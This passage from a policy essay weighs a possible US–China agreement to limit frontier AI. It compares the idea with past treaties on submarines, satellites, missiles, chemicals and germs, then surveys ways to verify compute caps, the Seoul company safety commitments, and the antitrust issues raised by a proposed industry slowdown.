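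The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same forum, objects that Coe and Vaynman make non-proliferation too central. He thinks the superpowers came together because the Soviet Union had caught up and each could destroy the other. Moscow cared mainly about West Germany. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, because West Germany had by then signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a nuclear India might be useful against China. Washington was similarly lenient with Pakistan in the 1980s.

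### Do the United States and China have the same incentive?

So far, Washington and Beijing are behaving more like the superpowers of the 1950s, which shared nuclear technology when they thought it would win them friends. Washington licenses chip exports to the Gulf, and Chinese companies release their model weights for anyone to use. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, finds that more suppliers of nuclear technology enter the market and compete harder when no cartel restrains them, and the same seems likely for AI.

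Mallaby argues that in 2022 Washington could either treat China as the main danger and deny it chips, or work with China to keep the technology from terrorists and hostile states, but could hardly do both. McGuire answers that Biden's officials considered joint control and rejected it. They believed the United States could keep a lasting lead, and they doubted that China would cooperate in good faith because, in McGuire's view, Chinese officials see arms control as a trick that helped defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. But he allows for narrower cooperation, noting that Washington quietly discussed with Moscow the coded locks that stop anyone from firing a stolen warhead.

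If Nuti is right, an AI equivalent of the 1968 treaty may have to wait until China catches up or both countries are badly frightened. Their strongest shared interest now is probably keeping hacking tools away from criminals, and Chinese officials have said they want to do this.

Leverage over other countries depends on the rule. Washington could do most of the coercing alone for a cap on training, because a country it refused chips could not get enough from Huawei, which can't yet make enough for China. *A subtle call to greatness* offers some support from the nuclear case. In 1995 the United States, without help from a rival superpower, won the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers together had failed to get during the Cold War. But by then the treaty was 25 years old and nearly every country had joined.

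As Chinese chips improve, Washington would increasingly need Beijing to refuse to sell to the same customers. Beijing can also withhold rare earths. In October 2025 it announced controls, modelled on the American rule, on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended them as part of a truce with Trump.

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would need China's cooperation from the start. If Washington threatened to cut off a French developer for releasing a dangerous model, France could point to an equally capable one from the Chinese company Moonshot. AI Frontiers argues that an export cartel works only when its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips broadly meet that condition, but published models don't because they are available to everyone.

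### What would other governments want in return?

Countries that gave up the bomb were promised help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The second promise has caused lasting resentment. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) counts at least 122 countries among those that think the nuclear powers have made too little progress. Other governments would probably ask Trump and Xi for similar things, starting with proof that American and Chinese labs were accepting limits too.

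They would also want access to good models. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Paul Scharre proposed giving countries that accepted controls easier access to very capable models for peaceful use. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, wondered in the same article whether countries needed this help, since AI companies are eager to sell to them anyway. Free Chinese models have strengthened his doubt. The offer would be worth much more if the agreement also stopped the most capable models' weights from being published, because countries could then no longer download them.

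Supplier countries would have their own demands. The Netherlands might support an agreement that let ASML sell more to China under inspection. Taiwan would worry that Trump was trading away its advantage in chips, which many Taiwanese regard as part of their defence. Taiwan also could not easily join the agreement, because Beijing claims the island and would refuse to sign alongside its government.

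West Germany gave up the idea of building its own nuclear bomb partly because American weapons protected it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a guarantee that allies could always use the best American models to defend their networks. France would be harder to satisfy, because it has wanted technology independent of Washington since it built its own bomb. After the 18 days in June when no foreigner could use Fable 5, French officials would want that guarantee in writing, and might still prefer to keep paying for Mistral.

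## How have treaties bound private companies, and how was compliance checked?

Every government that joined an AI agreement would have to pass its duties on to companies, then convince the other governments that the companies had complied. Governments have tried this with submarines, satellites, missiles, chemicals and germs. They failed with submarines and germs, for different reasons.

### Krupp's Dutch design office

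The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or buy submarines, even for commercial use. The ban took away a large part of the arms maker Krupp's business, because its Germaniawerft shipyard in Kiel had been one of the main U-boat builders. The treaty bound the German state, which was supposed to enforce the ban at home, and Allied officers could enter German shipyards and factories to check compliance.

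In July 1922, Germaniawerft and two other German shipbuilders founded a company in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (engineering office for shipbuilding), or IvS. The German navy helped pay for it. IvS designed submarines for foreign navies. This was legal for a Dutch company, and it kept German U-boat designers in practice. A Spanish yard and a Finnish yard built submarines to IvS plans, and these served as prototypes for later German classes. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first new one 11 days later.

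*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that British and French officials thought the Allied inspectors' supervision of Germany's army and aircraft industry had worked while it lasted. But inspectors in Kiel could not see submarine drawings kept in The Hague, and the treaty's limits on submarines did not cover the knowledge of how to design them. The German government also had no wish to stop Krupp, since its own navy was funding the work.

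A lab could similarly develop a banned training method at a subsidiary in a country that hadn't joined the agreement. If the lab's home government approved, nobody there would report it.

### Who answers for a private satellite?

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, companies may operate in space, but each state is internationally responsible for what its companies do there and must give them "authorization and continuing supervision". Another article makes states liable for damage that their space objects cause to other countries. Article VI was a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962, the year the American telephone company AT&T paid NASA to launch its communications satellite Telstar, the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space, and the United States refused.

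The companies do not sign the treaties, but their governments have a good reason to regulate them. American satellite operators need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission. In 2017 the commission refused one to Swarm Technologies, a start-up, because its satellites might have been too small to track. Swarm launched four of them anyway, on an Indian rocket, and the commission fined it $900,000.

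Foreign inspectors don't visit American satellite factories under the Outer Space Treaty. Other countries can track satellites by radar and telescope, and they rely on each government to deal with its own companies. A US–China agreement could copy the treaty's Article VI in a sentence or two, so that neither president could escape responsibility by saying that a lab had acted alone. But radar and telescopes can't detect a training run, so each government would still need some way to find out what the other country's labs had done.

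### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A private company, Hercules, made the rocket motors for one of them, the Pershing II, at its plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty let the Soviet Union post inspectors at the plant's gate around the clock, and gave the United States the same right at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, describes Magna as the only American defence plant ever to have continuous Soviet inspection.

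The government needed help from Hercules, which had not negotiated the treaty. Officials and the company put a two-mile double fence around the 185-acre site and trained every employee in the treaty and in security. The start was difficult, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, but the general in charge later praised the company's cooperation.

The first 22 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988, and the treaty allowed up to 30. They patrolled the fence and watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that left the fenced area each week. They examined any cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing's first stage. American escorts stayed with them and confirmed their measurements. The inspectors could not enter the plant, where Hercules was still making other rocket motors.

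According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arrangement went largely as the negotiators had intended, apart from a dispute over an American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. It ended on schedule in May 2001. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Hercules was easy to bind because it had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty took effect, and it had sold them to the US government, which signed the treaty. An AI lab, by contrast, would have to accept inspectors while still making its most valuable product.

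### Five thousand chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into private industry. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention therefore sorts chemicals by danger and requires each member to pass laws making its companies declare production above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague, then sends inspectors.

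In 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out 241 industry inspections. Roughly 5,000 sites were subject to inspection, so an average site could expect a visit about once in 20 years. Plants with more dangerous chemicals are inspected more often. At a plant making ordinary organic chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than a day. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year at plants in the less dangerous categories.

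Chemical manufacturers helped to design these rules, and some hosted trial inspections before the convention existed. Members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join, and the American industry association warned the Senate that staying out could cost its companies $600 million a year in exports. Even so, inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000, because Congress was slow to pass the implementing law.

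Governments committed the best-known breaches since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, such as Syria's use of sarin in 2017. It is hard to tell how much credit inspections deserve for the lack of prominent breaches by companies, since a company that wanted to make nerve gas would be unlikely to do it in a plant it had declared. To check undeclared sites, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

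### The protocol that drug companies opposed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union exploited this by hiding a huge weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, some of them to private laboratories and factories.

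The Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would do little to catch cheats. The American drug makers' association had opposed routine visits. A drug company's most valuable property may be a microbe it has spent years improving, and a visitor who left with a few cells could grow more of it. Russian inspectors had visited Pfizer plants in 1994 under a separate arrangement, and the industry had bad memories of those visits. Unlike the chemical manufacturers, the drug makers faced no loss of trade if the protocol failed.

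The companies were only part of the reason, because Washington also had biodefence secrets to protect. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. American officials also reasonably doubted that a short visit would be enough to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant.

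Frontier AI is more like the drug industry than like Hercules, whose rocket motors were too large for a visitor to hide and carry out of the plant. A visitor who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole product.

### Why did some of these treaties work?

| Case | Who owned the technology | How the duty reached the firm | How others checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1919 | Krupp and other private shipbuilders | A ban on Germany, which Berlin was supposed to enforce | Allied inspectors in Germany | The firms moved design work abroad with the navy's help |
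| Satellites, 1967 | Governments and, increasingly, companies | National licences | Radar and telescopes | Companies mostly comply; regulators fine some that don't |
| Missiles, 1987 | Hercules, working for the US government | Arrangements between Hercules and the government | Soviet inspectors at the gate | Monitoring worked for 13 years |
| Chemicals, 1993 | Mostly private companies | National laws | Declarations and about 240 visits a year | Few known breaches by declared plants |
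| Germs, 2001 | Drug companies and laboratories | National laws, had the protocol passed | Proposed declarations and visits | Washington rejected the protocol |

The treaties that worked were ones the company's own government wanted to work. Krupp and Hercules were both private arms makers, and they behaved differently mostly because Berlin and Washington wanted different things. The successful checks were also narrow. A Soviet inspector measured crates and learned little about how Hercules made its motors.

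The companies also usually had some reason to go along. Chemical manufacturers kept their export markets, satellite operators got legal permission to operate, and Hercules had already stopped making the product it had to give up. A cap on training would offer the leading labs much less, unless they believed it would also hold back their rivals.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule. Four of them concerned objects or substances that an inspector could measure, and the fifth, satellites, needed no inspectors.

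### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side has to see enough to know that the other is complying, but the same access may also expose the other side's weaknesses.

Their model has two states, one that could secretly arm and one that watches it. Arming costs the first state *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave it better off by G than if the deal had simply collapsed. The watching state notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. By keeping the deal, the two together save S, the cost of a race or a war, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. A deal without inspections can hold only if

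δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose if the other state finds out, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 60, S is 10, *k* is 1 and δ is close to 1. The deal then needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection in each period. If satellites and spies provide only a 20 per cent chance, the two states need inspectors as well. But inspections can make the inspected state easier to attack, and at some point that state would be safer with no deal.

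If λ doubles to 0.2, even guaranteed detection is not enough, because cheating succeeds too often before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that states can arm only a little in one period. That assumption was reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but it is less safe for AI if a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage.

A government that blocks inspectors because it fears them can appear to be hiding violations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in the inspection teams. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. If China kept American inspectors out of a data centre, the United States would probably suspect a secret training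 run, though China might only be protecting its military.

In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides settled for more limited access, with continuous monitoring at one plant each and equipment that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

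Evidence that reassures a foreign government may also help a company's competitors. A record of a training run could show how a lab designed its model or what data it bought. The US government might accept that risk in exchange for knowing what China was doing, but the lab would suffer most of the harm. The lab might worry about American rivals at least as much as Chinese ones.

Better technology doesn't necessarily help with verification. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that AI tools better at detecting violations are also better at inferring secrets from the same records. Daley also recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government was willing to accept rather than a calculation by seismologists, and the treaty signed that summer did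 not ban underground tests.

### What the November 2025 draft would require of companies

The most detailed proposal for checking a limit on AI is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. Their draft therefore sets strict limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A milder agreement could raise these limits and keep much of the system for checking them.

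The draft binds companies through their governments. Each state must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. Before a company starts a run that needs approval, its government must submit a report with "all training code, all training data, and an estimate of the total FLOP". American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could insist on changes and demand copies of the model as it trained, but they could not take data away.

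Companies could keep their chips and data centres but might have to accept resident auditors from both countries. Agreements that stop employees from reporting violations would be "void and unenforceable".

No leading lab would volunteer for this. The drug makers fought a protocol that required far less, and it is hard at present to imagine a Chinese official reading OpenAI's training code. If the cap were higher, inspectors might need to know only how much computing a lab had done, and the lab could keep most of its secrets.

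### Finding the chips

A limit on large training runs is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes checks within a country, such as those that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, from checks between rival governments. An AI cap would need both, because the US government would have to know what OpenAI was doing, and the Chinese government would have to be able to test what the US government reported.

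New chips are the easier ones to track, because a few companies make nearly all of the best chips and the memory they use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would need access to Huawei's suppliers in China as well as to TSMC.

Existing chips are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular owners. Much of the remainder probably belongs to companies that investigators could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might stay unaccounted for, and some could be smuggled. Even when investigators know who owns the chips, they may not know where the chips are.

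Satellites can find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous on such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. This is weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The next table shows how easy each cluster is to find and how long it would need for a forbidden run. The times assume, as the draft treaty does, that an H100 works at half its top speed with low-precision arithmetic.

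| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly visible to satellites, unless someone hides it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Fits in a small room | 2 years | 200 years |

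At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could mostly ignore sites with fewer than a few thousand chips, because a training run there would take too long. At the draft's limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find containers of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. They also warn that a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 chips or more.

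Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could also carry out a large run together. This is partly why they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

### Declaring a data centre

Declarations would work much as they do for chemical plants, but on a tighter schedule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments have 120 days to list every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The list gives each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and serial numbers where they exist. Governments update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

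Taiwan would not have to sign an agreement to take part in it. It has never been able to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a separate state, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, which would get around China's refusal to sign alongside Taiwan.

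For undeclared sites, the draft borrows the chemical convention's challenge inspection but requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of itself, which could make the procedure useless. Under the chemical convention, a government can stop an inspection only if three quarters of the council agree.

### What are the chips doing?

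Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. One approach is to account for every hour of chip time. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much as they can, and the hours they cannot confirm must be too few for a forbidden run.

The margin for error depends on the cap. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of them, those hours would be enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. That would exceed the draft treaty's limit, but it is only about 1 per cent of a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

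*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such declarations. Chips could keep secure logs of their own work. Separate devices could record the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. The other three ways rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues think any one of the six could be enough if governments fully developed it, but many of the devices don't exist yet.

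Inspectors could test a declaration by repeating part of the work and checking whether they got the same result. They would need a computer that both governments trust not to leak the lab's code, which is hard to build. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding some of this difficulty by recording traffic on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. This is somewhat like watching the gate at Magna, but someone would still have to work out from the recording what the chips did.

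A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training one model together exchange far more data than chips answering questions, so Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions. This looks promising because it needs little new technology and no access to code, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

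### Who would report a violation?

Employees may notice violations that monitoring instruments miss. Much of Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and by one account an employee exposed the Toshiba sale. The draft treaty would require governments to protect people who report violations, offer them and their families asylum, and provide a confidential way to contact the treaty's technical body.

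Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China. An engineer at OpenAI could find a lawyer, a journalist and perhaps another job. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to an international body would risk prison, and an offer of asylum would be little help if the engineer couldn't leave the country. Washington would therefore learn less from whistleblowers than Beijing would, and might want more inspections in return.

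### Which methods are ready?

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Ready for large sites | Small or hidden sites |
| Inspectors who visit and count chips | Ready | Needs many people and access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready once governments pass the laws | Depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Close, with small changes to existing equipment | New training methods that need less communication |
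| Repeating declared work | Research | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Traffic recorders and power sensors | Research and early designs | Tampering, and data that are hard to interpret |
| Secure logs and locks inside chips | Partly in use, but not safe against a government | Two to five more years of work, and older chips |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as "currently deployable", but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that access could often substitute for technology. The two sides could begin with a modest agreement now if they allow inspectors in, but would otherwise have to wait for devices that can do the inspectors' job.

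### Does the number of companies matter?

For a cap on training, inspectors would care more about the number of data centres than the number of companies. About ten developers are near the frontier, but each may train at several sites and share a cloud company's site with many others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate covers data centres of every kind, and there must be more large ones by now.

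The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, so monitoring a few hundred large AI sites would be a familiar kind of job. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at a nuclear power plant, and the same staffing at 1,000 AI sites would require 2,000 people. Teams of 30, the size of the one at Magna, would require 30,000. Tens of thousands of small sites would be too many for either approach. The feasibility of inspection therefore depends more on the level of the cap than on whether there are six labs or twelve.

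The number of companies matters again when the evidence comes from people, because each lab has its own staff to interview and its own lawyers. To check compliance with a rule on testing models before release, inspectors would have to deal with every developer, wherever its chips were.

### Rules that inspectors of data centres can't check

Better algorithms let developers build more capable models without exceeding a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs a site with 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,000 in two years, and satellites could no longer reliably find a site that small.

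The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would enforce the ban through interviews, employment records and the resident auditors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of, but admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could escape notice. IvS posed the same problem, because a government that can count submarines can't easily stop people from learning how to design them.

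A lab could also train a small model below the limit for a narrow purpose such as hacking, or adapt a larger published model. The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 100 H100s, which would fit in a container, could do that much training in 12 days.

Internal use may be the most serious gap. A company that has trained a powerful model within the rules can use it to write code or do research without releasing anything. Scher and colleagues say checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models could clearly speed up the development of superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading labs. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre was running only permitted models could miss the work that produced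 the next model.

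## Should the companies be given a seat, or be merged into state projects?

An inspector at a data centre might not notice that a lab was using its own models to build better ones, but the lab's engineers would know. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do. Some people conclude that the companies should help negotiate an agreement and sign it themselves. Others would merge the labs or put them under government control, so each president would have fewer companies to manage.

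### Companies as signatories

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) makes the best-known case for including the companies. Ian Bremmer runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then headed Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models. They argue that outside China a few companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them, so any rules that leave these companies out will fail. They want the companies to attend summits and be "signatories to any agreements on AI", but without the same rights as states, which would keep a final veto. They expect that companies that help write the rules will need less punishment later.

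They also propose a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body through which finance ministries and central banks watch for threats to the financial system. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies and could order the removal of a dangerous open-weight model, though that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

A lab that signed an agreement would become a party to it, but the other parties would seem to gain little. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so China could not sue OpenAI there. The US government would still have to punish violations, and with the right law it could punish a lab that had signed nothing. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves want binding laws and do not consider voluntary pledges a substitute.

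The case for consulting the labs on practical details is stronger. They could let officials try out ways of checking a training run, much as chemical manufacturers hosted trial inspections. A lab that helped design the checks might also lobby less against them in Congress.

The International Labour Organization has gone further than consultation since 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a new convention needs two thirds of the votes, so governments can't pass one alone. But employers don't sign the convention. Each state decides whether to ratify it and, if it does, binds its companies through national law. The United States has ratified only 14 of the roughly 190 conventions.

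If an AI body copied this system, an American lab could vote against its government, but a Chinese lab would hardly dare to. The labour organisation had the same problem during the Cold War, when delegates who supposedly spoke for Soviet employers and workers took their instructions from the state. Partly for this reason, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave notice in 1975 that the United States would leave. It left in 1977 and returned in 1980. Giving companies votes would probably make a US–China agreement harder to reach, and would do little to help either government keep it.

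### What the companies promised in Seoul

AI companies came closest to signing an international agreement of their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others were Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax.

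In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. But each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

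Many companies missed the deadline. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework that November. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, also counts Mistral and Inflection among the companies without one. Suleyman had left Inflection for Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit.

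Twelve companies published frameworks even though the promise to do so carried no penalties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

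The low scores partly result from comparing a new industry with much older ones. The wording is more worrying for anyone hoping to build an agreement on these promises. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide. Some became weaker when the companies revised them. Several measure risk against what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the whole industry, as they could under DeepSeek's tiers.

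Stelling and colleagues judged what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. California has since made large developers publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing power.

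One clause in the Seoul text could still be useful because it calls for the companies' thresholds to align with international agreements their home governments are party to. If Trump and Xi agreed on a threshold for hacking ability, OpenAI and Z.ai would already have promised to take account of it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would not have, because they never signed the text.

### Why can't rival labs just agree to slow down?

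In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei writes that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

Amodei knew that American antitrust law might prevent talks between the labs. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but thought the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

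Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

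The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that four public statements amounted to an agreement. If the labs did make one, though, a good motive might not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought competition was dangerous should ask Congress to change the law.

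A pact would also be hard to enforce. In the price-fixing model, six labs held back only if they were patient or faced a heavy fine, and private companies can't fine one another. An American court also wouldn't enforce a contract that broke antitrust law, so a lab could leave the pact whenever it saw an advantage.

The government could still reduce the antitrust risk for labs that talk to each other. A section of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Officials used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the section to increase supply, so it would suit an exchange of safety research better than a slowdown in AI development.

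An agreement between American and Chinese labs would face the same antitrust law. In 1968 Japanese and European steelmakers, under pressure from Washington, wrote to the secretary of state promising to limit their shipments to the United States. They renewed the promise in 1972, and an American consumer group sued. A federal judge held that the president had no power to exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court later set that part of the ruling aside, and Congress passed a law protecting the steelmakers. If Trump wanted OpenAI and Moonshot to sign an agreement with each other, he would be wise to ask Congress for the same protection first.

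### Who would be writing the rules?

Critics of Amodei's proposal worry more about who would be in charge than about subscription prices. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would tend to protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

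The companies also lack democratic standing, since voters can remove a president who makes a bad agreement but not the head of Anthropic. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that technology companies can't claim to represent anyone, and warn that the companies might use a place in the negotiations to serve themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a danger that companies will set safety standards first, leaving governments less room to set their own.

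These are good reasons not to give the labs a vote or a private pact, but they don't count against listening to them in public. By November Amodei himself had turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposes: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs with the access of employees, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

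A law would solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also give Washington a way to punish a lab that broke the rules. The evaluators could be especially useful in an agreement with China, since they might see how labs use models internally, which data-centre inspectors would miss. They would need to work for someone other than the lab, and Beijing would need a reason to trust their reports.

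### From reporting duties to ownership

Governments could also make an agreement simpler by taking more control of the labs. The Cairo Review describes nationalisation as a matter of degree. Governments can decide who holds a model, who may use it and when a company may release it before they own any shares. The article predicts that Washington will move through three stages of growing control and consider a takeover only if those fail or a crisis occurs. The examples and the last column of the table apply these stages to the American events and legal limits described earlier.

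| Step | What the government does | American example | What the president could then promise China |
|---|---|---|---|
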